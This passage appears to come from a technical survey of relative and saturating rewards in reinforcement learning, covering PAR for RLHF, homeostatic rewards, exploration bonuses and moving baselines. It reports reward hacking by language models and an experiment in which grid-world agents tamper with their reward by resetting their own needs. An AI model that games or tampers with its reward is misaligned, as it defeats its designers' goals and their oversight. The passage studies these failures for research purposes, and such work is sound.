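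The sigmoid helps because the objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Fu's team gave this penalty a weight of 0.005. Suppose the original model writes the jargon one millionth as often as the good answer. Ignoring discounting, the best policy under the PAR reward writes the jargon about 1% as often as the good answer, while the best policy under the raw score writes it almost every time. A hard ceiling at 3 points would give both answers the same reward, so the jargon would remain one millionth as frequent as the good answer.

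Squashing also changes which risks are worthwhile. A model whose answers always beat the reference by 2 points gets a PAR reward of 0.88. A model whose answers lead by 6 points half the time and trail by 1 otherwise has a higher average lead, at 2.5 points, but its average PAR reward is only 0.63. PAR therefore favours a model that reliably beats the reference over one that sometimes beats it by more but otherwise falls short.

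A bounded reward should also make returns easier for the critic to predict, because they vary less. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the variance of returns, but with their discount factor of 0.999 it allows a variance of up to a million. A tighter limit follows from the fact that the model receives its PAR reward only once, at the end of the answer, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

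### Which curve works best?

The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, and the win rate was how often it judged the new answers better. Capping the raw score reduced reward hacking. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model had a similar effect, lowering the reward model's score while raising the win rate.

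They then compared several S-shaped curves. Models trained with curves centred on the reference score consistently won more often than models trained with the same curves applied to the raw score. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. They also tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted so that most of its rise came between leads of 2 and 4 points. At a lead of zero, its slope is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The model trained with this sigmoid improved slowly at first and later began to hack the reward.

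The next table shows results on two benchmarks after one pass through the training prompts. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are adjusted for answer length, and MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
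| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from a reward model that averages the weights of five (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped score was also bounded, but training with it still ruined the model, probably because its limits follow the running mean. As the model finds higher-scoring answers, the mean and the ceiling rise, so the model can always gain more from a higher score. In contrast, PAR's reference stays fixed during training.

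Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum also uses limits that can move, but it did much better. Each new maximum reduces how much a further point of reward adds to the rescaled value, which may have slowed the decline. In a second pass through the prompts, the win rates of this method and WARM fell, while PAR's remained high.

These win rates make PAR look more useful than it probably is, because a developer would notice a model's answers turning into nonsense and go back to an earlier version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training. The reward also levels off during this period, and this helps show when to stop.

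### Where squashing helps less

The researchers repeated the comparison on a second dataset with four models. With PPO, training on the raw score eventually made three of them worse, while PAR kept their training stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, improved with either reward. To check the automatic judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from one PAR experiment. One preferred the trained model's answers in 70% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

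PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% using the raw score, and ended at 62% using PAR. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%). The team take the small effect as a sign that PAR works mainly by keeping the critic stable.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another possible explanation, since saturation has little effect if the learning rule then magnifies the remaining differences. Suppose four answers in a group of five lead the reference by 5 points and the fifth leads by 6. The sigmoid shrinks the difference between the fifth answer and the others from 1 to 0.004, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the best answer's advantage is 2 with either reward.

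Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of good and bad answers without a reward model, reached about 74% with Llama. This beat GRPO with either reward, so bounding the score isn't always the best response to an unreliable reward model.

The sigmoid is also still steep at the point where the reward model becomes less reliable. The preference probability matched the judge's win rate fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. An answer reaches 0.8 with a lead of only 1.4 points, and the sigmoid there still has nearly two thirds of its maximum slope.

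Flattening the reward sooner would further weaken the incentive to improve answers that already score well. Raising an answer's lead from 0 to 2 points increases the PAR reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds just 0.016. Even if the reward model is right about both improvements, training barely rewards the second. When scores are high, a saturating reward cannot distinguish excellent answers from ones that exploit the reward model. The designer could switch to better reference answers once the reward levels off, but repeated switches would create a rising ceiling, much like the one that probably ruined the clipped score.

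### Rewarding the relief of a need

Hunger saturates differently, because food is rewarding only until the animal has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. An animal has internal quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called its *set point*. The *drive* D measures how far the animal's internal state H is from the set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

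$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

If the heating robot's set point is 21 °C and its drive is the room's distance from that temperature in degrees, its drive in a 15 °C room is 6. Warming the room to 20 °C earns 5 points, and the last degree earns 1. Warming it further to 23 °C loses 2. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that eating beyond the set point is punished in the same way, whereas a clipped or squashed reward never falls as the score rises.

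Drive reduction is a differential reward, with the previous drive as its reference level. Without discounting, only the first and last drives affect the total, so an agent could spend most of its life far from the set point and lose no reward if it recovers at the end. With discounting, relief is worth more the sooner it comes. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that maximises discounted reward then also minimises discounted deviation from the set points. In an endless task, this follows from the earlier result that rewarding changes ranks policies in the same order as rewarding levels.

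A need of this kind can still make an agent plan ahead. In one experiment, animals received ethanol injections, which lower body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent, which learned to warm itself at the cue because this reduced the later deviation from normal temperature.

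Some researchers think saturating rewards would be safer for AI systems. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, propose safety tests built around homeostatic and bounded objectives. The argument is that an agent has less reason to take extreme actions if it can have enough of something. A robot that must keep its battery charged gains nothing from a second power station once the battery is full, while one rewarded for every unit of energy always gains from more. If the drive is the sum of squared needs, the agent also gains most by attending to its most neglected need, which discourages it from pursuing one goal at the expense of the others.

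One weakness of a saturating reward is that the agent may be unsure whether its needs will stay satisfied. A second power station might raise the chance of a full battery next year from 99% to 99.9%, so a small incentive to acquire resources remains. Another weakness is that the agent might change the measurement of its needs without satisfying them.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested that second possibility in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent sees only the squares around it. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1 point, with more for arriving sooner.

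Metoyer gave the agent three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or operating a door reduces the corresponding need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent is rewarded by the amount the drive falls and penalised when it rises.

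In half of the main experiments, an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action is *reward tampering*, because the agent changes an input to its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The most an agent can earn from relief is 0.75. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step t. The discounted total is then

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots$$

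In the total reward, the starting drive, $D_0$, appears once, with a plus sign. Each later drive appears first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and a slightly smaller weight. The final drive appears only with a minus sign. Because the drive is never negative, the later drives cannot raise the total above $D_0$, which is 0.75. Resetting the needs makes the next drive zero, which is still not negative, so the limit holds. An agent that resets its needs at the start earns 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, they return to 0.5 after 80 steps, and the agent loses 0.75 along the way. A second reset only recovers that loss.

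An episode that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. On 200 layouts, Metoyer compared this limit with the return from solving the task. When the agent could reset its needs, the best solving route tested earned at least 1.46 on every layout, almost twice the limit. That route included one or two resets, but in a smaller version of the grid, resets raised the best return by less than 0.05.

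### The agents that never learned the task

The agents learned with PPO for two million steps, with twenty runs per setting. In half of the settings, PPO normalised the advantages in each small batch, dividing them by their standard deviation.

| Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised | Runs that solved DoorKey with the reset | Runs that solved it without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
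| 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, 2 of 80 runs learned the task with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, the reset reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

The trained agents' choices remained close to random, so the records don't quite support the conclusion that the agents had become addicted to the reset. Random actions would use the reset on 14% of steps, and the trained agents used it on 6% to 27%, depending on the setting. At the slower growth rate, they used it less often than random actions would. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

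When Metoyer replayed the agents on the 200 layouts, they earned 93% to 96% of the maximum relief, but their total return was around 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

The agents also had chances to learn. In 79 of the 80 runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 runs in which the agent reached the goal but ultimately failed, only 7 showed partial learning followed by a decline. In most runs, the agent reached the goal by accident and never learned to repeat it.

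Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so it already gets most of the available relief. Each reset brings an immediate reward, while success at the goal is rare, so the frequent rewards may outweigh the rare one in PPO's updates.

The reset also removes a useful hint. At the start of an episode, picking up the key earns 0.25 because the agent's need to pick something up is 0.5. Ten steps after a reset, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, the same action earns only about 0.004. But losing this hint can't explain the whole failure, because agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could trigger themselves than with no such signal. With normalised advantages, agents with no needs and only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a reset.

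### A price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset, using the slower growth rate and normalised advantages.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In the smaller grid, the best policy stops resetting once the penalty for a reset exceeds about 0.011. The agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in between. At 0.1, seven of the twenty runs still averaged at least one reset per episode, and the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset, but all twenty solved the task.

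A rough calculation suggests why a reset penalty of 0.01 was too small. With Metoyer's γ of 0.99, an agent that acts at random for a whole episode loses about 0.14 points to resets when the penalty is 0.01, and 1.4 points when it is 0.1. It can gain at most 0.75 points from relief. It can therefore gain points overall at the lower penalty, but at the higher one it loses points overall unless it reaches the goal.

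The result at 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. He recorded his predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses turned out to be wrong. One of the wrong hypotheses was that growing needs would speed up learning by giving the agent a sense of urgency. Agents whose needs never grew learned about as fast, so the signal probably helped by rewarding each useful step once rather than by acting like hunger.

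In other failures, agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again without any reset. This happened more often when needs grew faster: in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, agents that did this earned a negative total from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. Metoyer's formula for predicting this behaviour failed, and he wrongly predicted that it would persist in the second task. It occurred only with normalised advantages, which he also had not expected. Turning normalisation off does not solve the problem, because agents with only the task reward then never learned DoorKey.

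### What a limit on the reward does not limit

The experiment, by a single author, covers only two simple grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. PPO received a small bonus for varying its choices. The failed agents acted almost at random, so a different bonus might have changed the result. The reset was always available, which may not be true of a real system. Metoyer worked out how much reward an agent would get for solving the task only after the experiments. The times at which he recorded his predictions are self-reported, although anyone can check that the files match the fingerprints he published.

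These limitations make it hard to say how often the problem would occur elsewhere. But the cap of 0.75 is a mathematical fact, and the comparison with solving routes shows that abandoning the task was a poor choice on every layout tested. The agents abandoned it anyway. A limit on the reward can guarantee that abandoning the task is never the best policy, but not that a learner will find the best policy. Designers also need to check how much reward the agent can get by acting at random, because learning starts from random behaviour.

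## Should the reference level of a reward reset between episodes?

A saturating reward stops increasing once the agent has enough of what is being rewarded. A reward can also run out because the agent has already earned it, for example if the designer rewards only improvements on the best level reached so far. If that record resets at the start of each episode, the agent can earn the reward again by repeating the achievement. A *non-resetting* reward keeps the record across episodes, so the agent gets no further reward for a skill it has mastered, and the skill may decay as training continues.

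### Paying only for a new record

Write $x_t$ for the level reached at step t and $m_t$ for the best level before it. The reward is

$$r_t = \max(0,\; x_t - m_t)$$

Suppose a robot starts on the ground and climbs to 1, 3, 2 and then 4 metres. It earns 1, 2, 0 and 1 points. The total of 4 is its final record height minus its starting height, whatever route it takes. Slipping back and climbing again earns nothing extra, so this reward avoids the loophole that let the bicycle earn reward by going in circles. However, the robot loses no points if it falls off at the end, so a designer who wants it to stay up should reward its current height instead.

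Here is what the same robot earns over five episodes, starting from the ground each time.

| Episode | Highest point | Reward if the record resets | Reward if the record carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 m | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 m | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 m | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 m | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 23 | 6 |

In the third episode, the robot repeats its best climb. If the record carries over, the robot earns the same as it would by lying on the ground, and lying still is better if climbing uses any energy. A value learner gradually lowers its estimate for climbing until the two options look equal. A policy-gradient learner gets no signal in favour of climbing, so noise or training on other tasks can overwrite the skill.

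The objective subtracts the reference level from the reward, and the agent's own success raises that level. If each episode's return counts only the rewards from that episode, the agent ignores how the higher reference level reduces its rewards in later episodes.

The agent also needs to know the record, because the best action can depend on it. Suppose the robot can take a safe route to 4 metres or a risky one that reaches 8 metres a fifth of the time and otherwise fails at once. With a record of 0, the safe route earns 4 points and the risky one averages 1.6. With a record of 5, the safe route earns nothing and the risky one averages 0.6. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) therefore add the record to the state the agent observes. They prove that maximising the sum of these rewards then maximises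 the expected best level of the episode.

They used the same idea to keep a simulated lunar lander from going too fast. At each step, the agent was penalised only if its speed exceeded its previous maximum in that episode. Over five runs per setting, this penalty consistently gave a better trade-off between top speed and the other goals than penalising the squared speed at every step. The maximum reset with each episode, so the agent had a reason to control its speed every time.

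### Novelty that the agent uses up

Exploration bonuses usually have a reference that doesn't reset between episodes, because they compare each situation with everything the agent has seen in training. In a simple version, the bonus for the Nth visit to a state is 1/√N, so it is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting does not work when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same one twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent meets. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on similar ones. The first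 network always gives the same output for the same observation, which removes one cause of the noisy-television problem.

The second network keeps its training from one game to the next, so the bonus does not reset. Burda and colleagues also let the return from the bonus run past the end of a game. They describe a player, Alice, who attempts a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room. If her return stopped at game over, she would lose the bonus from all future discoveries if she failed, and she might never try the jump. But failing only means she has to replay familiar parts of the game.

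The return from the task reward, unlike the return from the novelty bonus, stops at the end of each episode. If it continued across episodes, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. The novelty bonus is much less open to this exploit because restarting does not restore it. If the bonus did reset each episode and its return continued across episodes, the agent could gain from restarting. The two returns need separate value estimates, which the method adds together.

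Burda and colleagues first trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus alone. Agents whose return continued past game over found more rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. In four of the five runs with continuing returns, the agent's best score was 6,700, but scores weren't consistently high. The agents had no incentive to keep picking up objects once this became repetitive, just as the climbing robot had no reason to repeat its best climb.

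When the researchers added the task reward, the agent still reached more rooms if the return continued past game over, but the difference was smaller and average scores were similar. They suggest that the task reward preserved useful behaviour. It is given for the same key in every game, so the agent keeps having a reason to collect it.

### Losing the way back to a frontier

A used-up bonus can also stop an agent from finishing its exploration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this *detachment*. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonuses there, and then wanders by chance into the east maze. Once it has explored the east maze completely, little bonus is left near the start. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent no longer earns a bonus along the path to it.

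Perfect value estimates would still include the bonus beyond that path, although discounting would reduce it. At a γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 200 steps away adds 0.13 to the estimate. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to this distance combined with forgetting, because it is difficult to keep a network's value estimates accurate for an area the agent no longer visits.

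Restoring the bonuses slowly, like needs that return over time, might not help because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, the agent could repeat the whole cycle. Storing past experience could help the agent remember the west maze, but the store would have to be large enough to keep that data until the agent needed it.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, instead keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a situation from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, then explores from that point and adds any new situations to the archive. The archive persists throughout the search, but the algorithm doesn't depend on a bonus to return to earlier situations. Finally, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes.

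Go-Explore averaged about 43,800 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, while the best earlier agents with exploration bonuses averaged around 11,500. This does not prove that detachment held those agents back, because during the search Go-Explore could return to earlier states by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which the other agents could not do. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the method, still presents detachment as a hypothesis about earlier algorithms.

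*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one part of the remedy, exploration after arrival, by turning it on and off within the same algorithm. This exploration helped agents reach more varied states, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of used-up bonuses.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

A bonus that resets makes the path to the west maze pay again in every episode. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, use this to keep an agent exploring. Their agent has a memory that starts each episode empty, and its bonus depends on how much the current situation differs from those already in the memory. A lifetime factor α, based on random network distillation, then multiplies the episode bonus:

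$$r^{\text{novelty}}_t = r^{\text{episode}}_t \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

If a situation is new to the agent, α might be 3, which triples the bonus. As the situation becomes familiar over many episodes, α falls to 1 and stays there, so the agent can always earn the basic bonus for a first visit within an episode.

A bonus that never disappears can distract the agent from its task. In Pong, where the highest score is 21, an agent with a single policy trained on both the task reward and the bonus scored −9.4. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to follow 32 policies with different weights on the bonus, including zero. The policy with zero weight scored 19.6.

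They also measured the effect of the lifetime factor on the single-policy agent, with three runs per game.

| Game | Episode bonus only | With the lifetime factor |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 8,700 |
| Private Eye | 40,600 | 60,600 |
| Pitfall! | 15,200 | 9,400 |

The Pitfall! scores varied widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suggest that the factor may have hurt performance there because many rooms look alike, so the agent gets little extra reward for finding a new one. An on-screen timer may also have made familiar rooms look new.

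### When each kind of bonus works

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared the two kinds directly in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. Their lifetime bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits over all of training. Their episode bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. They varied the number of maps in MultiRoom, where an agent had to cross a series of rooms with deadly lava walls. Each score is an average of five runs, and scores near 1 are almost perfect.

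| Task | Maps | What counted as new | Lifetime bonus | Episode bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Position | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Position | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Position | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Game message | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Corridors | 1 | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 |

When there are many maps, the lifetime bonus for a position runs out even though the goal may be at that position on the next map. A message such as "The door opens!" means progress on every map, so a lifetime bonus for new messages works well. Henaff and colleagues conclude that a lifetime bonus works if the same features lead to high value in every episode. The choice of reference therefore depends on both what the designer counts as new and how much the environment changes.

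An episode bonus has the opposite weakness. Suppose there are ten corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and walking down any of them takes a whole episode. Each corridor earns the same episode bonus, so an agent that has settled on a wrong one has no reason to switch. With a lifetime bonus, the agent would try another corridor because the bonus for the first runs out after repeated visits.

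Multiplying the two bonuses scored at least 0.83 in all four settings where the researchers tried it, including Corridors and MultiRoom with unlimited maps. It also improved results across 16 further tasks, while adding the bonuses brought no meaningful gain. When the bonuses are added, the lifetime bonus shrinks during training, so the episode bonus soon dominates. Multiplying them lets the lifetime bonus keep affecting which new places give the largest combined bonus.

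The product is not always the best choice. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic homes, it beat the lifetime bonuses but not the episode bonus, with three runs per method.

### Counting a language model's answers

The same choice arises when a language model learns to solve maths problems. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that ordinary training made models try fewer different answers, even on problems they had not yet solved. They added a bonus of 1/√N when a model gave the same final answer to a problem for the Nth time, and they kept the count going throughout training.

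This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. A wrong answer to a maths problem stays wrong, so the models learn nothing by checking it again, but they keep receiving a small bonus for it. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated wrong answers hurt performance on new problems.

A second version subtracted a constant such as 0.5, so that an answer earned a positive bonus for its first three appearances and a negative one after its fourth. When the model has mastered a problem and every answer in a group is right, the ordinary advantage is zero. Only the exploration term remains, and it would make the model less likely to repeat a familiar correct answer. Song and colleagues therefore set the bonus to zero in those groups. With this exception, the method beat ordinary training on nearly all test measures, averaged over three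 runs.

The exception may explain part of the gain. Subtracting a constant in every case would not change the expected update, but skipping the subtraction only when every answer is right adds, on average, a push towards getting every answer right.

Song and colleagues also tried a resetting reference, which penalised an answer for repeating others in the current batch. They report that the lifetime count mainly improves the accuracy of single answers, while the batch penalty improves the chance that at least one of several answers is right. The batch penalty keeps encouraging variety throughout training, so the finished model is more likely to still give varied answers.

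### Choosing when to reset

These cases support resetting the reference between episodes for anything the finished agent must keep doing. If a robot should climb on every outing, it needs to be rewarded for climbing each time. A reference that doesn't reset suits temporary encouragement to explore, provided a separate task reward continues to reinforce useful behaviour.

A reward whose reference level doesn't reset can also be the main objective if the result lasts without the agent repeating the behaviour that produced it. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) note in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* that in drug discovery, only the best molecule found in an attempt matters. Their objective covers a single attempt, but the same reasoning extends to a whole search, because chemists can write the molecule down and the agent never has to find it again. The learning-progress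 reward of Hou and colleagues also has a reference that carries over, the previous world model's error, and what the agent learns stays in the model unless later training overwrites it.

Resetting can be the wrong choice for exploration when one episode is too short to cover the alternatives, as in the corridors. An agent with a novelty bonus that resets also needs a way to stop pursuing the bonus once exploration is no longer useful, such as the policy in Never Give Up that gives the bonus zero weight.

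## Can an agent trained on relative reward keep up with a changing environment?

A reference level based on past experience can go out of date. If all rewards rise or fall, every action looks good or every action looks bad until the reference catches up. This lag can help, because an agent whose rewards suddenly fall short has a reason to try something else. Once the reference has caught up, though, the agent may no longer be able to tell a good environment from a bad one.

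### How fast should the reference move?

Suppose an agent estimates its average reward with a running average, as in reward centering, and the true average suddenly rises by 1. Each update removes a fraction β of the remaining error, so after t steps the estimate is still too low by $(1-\beta)^t$.

With a larger β, the estimate catches up sooner but is affected more by random variation in each reward. If the true level is steady and the rewards are independent, the estimate's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\beta/(2-\beta)}$ times that of a single reward.

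| Step size β | Error 100 steps after the jump | Steps to halve the error | Noise in the estimate, if a single reward has a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 7 | 0.23 |

While the estimate lags behind the rise, every centred reward is too high. The excess adds up to 1/β, which is 100 points at a β of 0.01 and 10 points at 0.1. It goes only to the actions the agent takes during that time, so they look better than untried actions. After a fall in rewards, the agent's usual actions look worse than untried ones, which encourages it to explore. Naik and colleagues suggest centring could be useful when the reward signal changes.

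The best step size, β, depends on how fast the level drifts. If the level moves at random by about 0.1 per step and individual rewards vary by about 1, a β of 0.095 gives the most accurate estimate. If the level moves by only 0.01 per step, the best β is about 0.01. A Kalman filter sets the step size by weighing the uncertainty of the old estimate against the noise in each new measurement. *K-Score* (2026) replaces ordinary reward normalisation with a Kalman filter in policy-gradient learning on classic control tasks. *EVPO* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as the two extremes of such a filter. PPO relies entirely on its critic's prediction and GRPO entirely on fresh scores, and neither choice is right throughout training.

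### Changing the scale without changing the values

Rewards can also change in size. An Atari agent may score tens of points early in training and thousands later. DQN handled this by clipping rewards, which hid the difference between large and small ones. In 2016 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative called PopArt. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets, and the network learns a normalised value n(s):

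$$V(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu$$

Whenever μ or σ changes, the same network output stands for a different value. PopArt adjusts the weights of the network's last layer at the same time to keep every V(s) the same. For example, with μ at 10 and σ at 4, an output of 0.5 means a value of 12. If μ moves to 20 and σ to 8, PopArt changes the output to −1, which still means 12. The reference can then move quickly without changing the values the agent has learned.

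In 2018 Matteo Hessel and colleagues trained one agent to play 57 Atari games. They kept separate statistics for each game, which prevented the high-scoring games from dominating the agent's training.

### A language model that outgrows its baseline

When a language model learns to solve maths problems, the problems stay the same but its success rate changes. A group of fresh answers gives an up-to-date baseline, but the model has to generate several answers to each prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) generates one answer and compares its reward with a stored estimate of the success rate on that prompt.

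The estimate consists of two counts, one of right answers and one of wrong ones. Before a new result is added, both counts are multiplied by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96. The factor is smaller if the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. The lower limit gives the estimate a memory of about 8 answers, and the upper limit about 25.

Suppose the counts are 2 right and 6 wrong, which gives an estimate of 25%, and the new answer is right. Its advantage is 0.75, because the method subtracts the estimate from before this answer was counted. The answer can't affect that baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. With the shorter memory, the counts then become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 34%. With the longer memory, it would rise from 25% to only 28%.

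*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using old results makes such an estimate biased but more accurate overall, provided the model changes slowly. To show roughly how slowly, the table gives the baseline's typical (root-mean-square) error for a prompt with a success rate near 50%.

| Improvement between visits to the prompt | Memory of 8 | Memory of 25 | Fresh group of 8 answers |
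|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

At 2 points per visit, the shorter memory's error rises to 0.21, and the fresh group is more accurate, although it needs eight times as many answers.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five maths competitions. With a majority vote over 32 answers, the model averaged 63.8% when trained with their method and 60.4% when trained with GRPO. Single-answer accuracy was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. Both methods used the same number of answers per step, but Xu and Ding's spread them over eight times as many prompts and sampled medium-difficulty prompts more often, so the baseline may not explain the whole gain. In a smaller test, removing the stored estimates hurt performance badly.

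A prompt's stored estimate changes only when the model answers that prompt again. If the model answers each prompt nine times during training, the initial estimate still has 30% of the weight in the final estimate with the shorter memory, and 42% with the longer one. However much the model has changed, the method never discounts old results faster than the shorter memory allows.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *BASIS* by updating all the estimates together. Before training, they score several of the model's answers to each prompt and store the scores. At each training step, they choose the one number that best fits the estimates to the current batch. When answers are marked right or wrong, this multiplies the estimated odds of success on every prompt by the same factor. With a factor of 4, an estimate of 20% becomes 50% and an estimate of 50% becomes 80%, even for prompts the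 model has not seen recently. They then refine each estimate using the scores of other prompts in the batch.

In the paper's tests, this baseline was more accurate with one new answer per prompt than the average of eight new answers. Qwen3-4B trained with it averaged 47.3% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 47.1% when trained with GRPO, and needed half as many new answers. In two GRPO variants, the new baseline lowered the average by 0.9 and 2.1 points, also with half as many answers. The method has difficulty with prompts the untrained model never solved, because it multiplies the model's odds of success, which remain zero.

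Another option is to predict the baseline from the language model's internal states, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proposes. The predictor keeps learning during training, and checks every 40 steps found no loss of accuracy. *BV-Blend* (2026) mixes past averages with the current group's scores and relies less on the past averages when they are uncertain.

### Agents that habituate and compare

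These methods keep the reference in the learning rule. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put it in the reward. They wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want, when both habits can make them unhappy. Their Q-learning agents received a mixture of three rewards:

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,(r - Q(s,a)) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

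The first term is the objective reward. The second subtracts the agent's expectation, which is its current estimate for the action. The third subtracts an aspiration level ρ chosen by the designer. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, learning rates and amounts of random exploration. They judged every agent by its total objective reward and reported the best agent of each kind.

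The main world was a seven-by-seven grid divided by walls. Food gave a reward of 1, poison gave −1, and all other squares, including sinkholes that were hard to leave, gave 0. Each score is an average over 100 versions of the world.

| World | Objective reward | Reward minus expectation | Reward minus aspiration | Expectation and aspiration together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed food, where the agent can stay (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
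| Fixed food, with a jump to a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food that moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped in the fixed worlds because it encouraged exploration, as Sun and colleagues' negative reward shift did with DQN. In the first world, the best aspiration level was 0.9, so an empty square gave a reward of −0.9.

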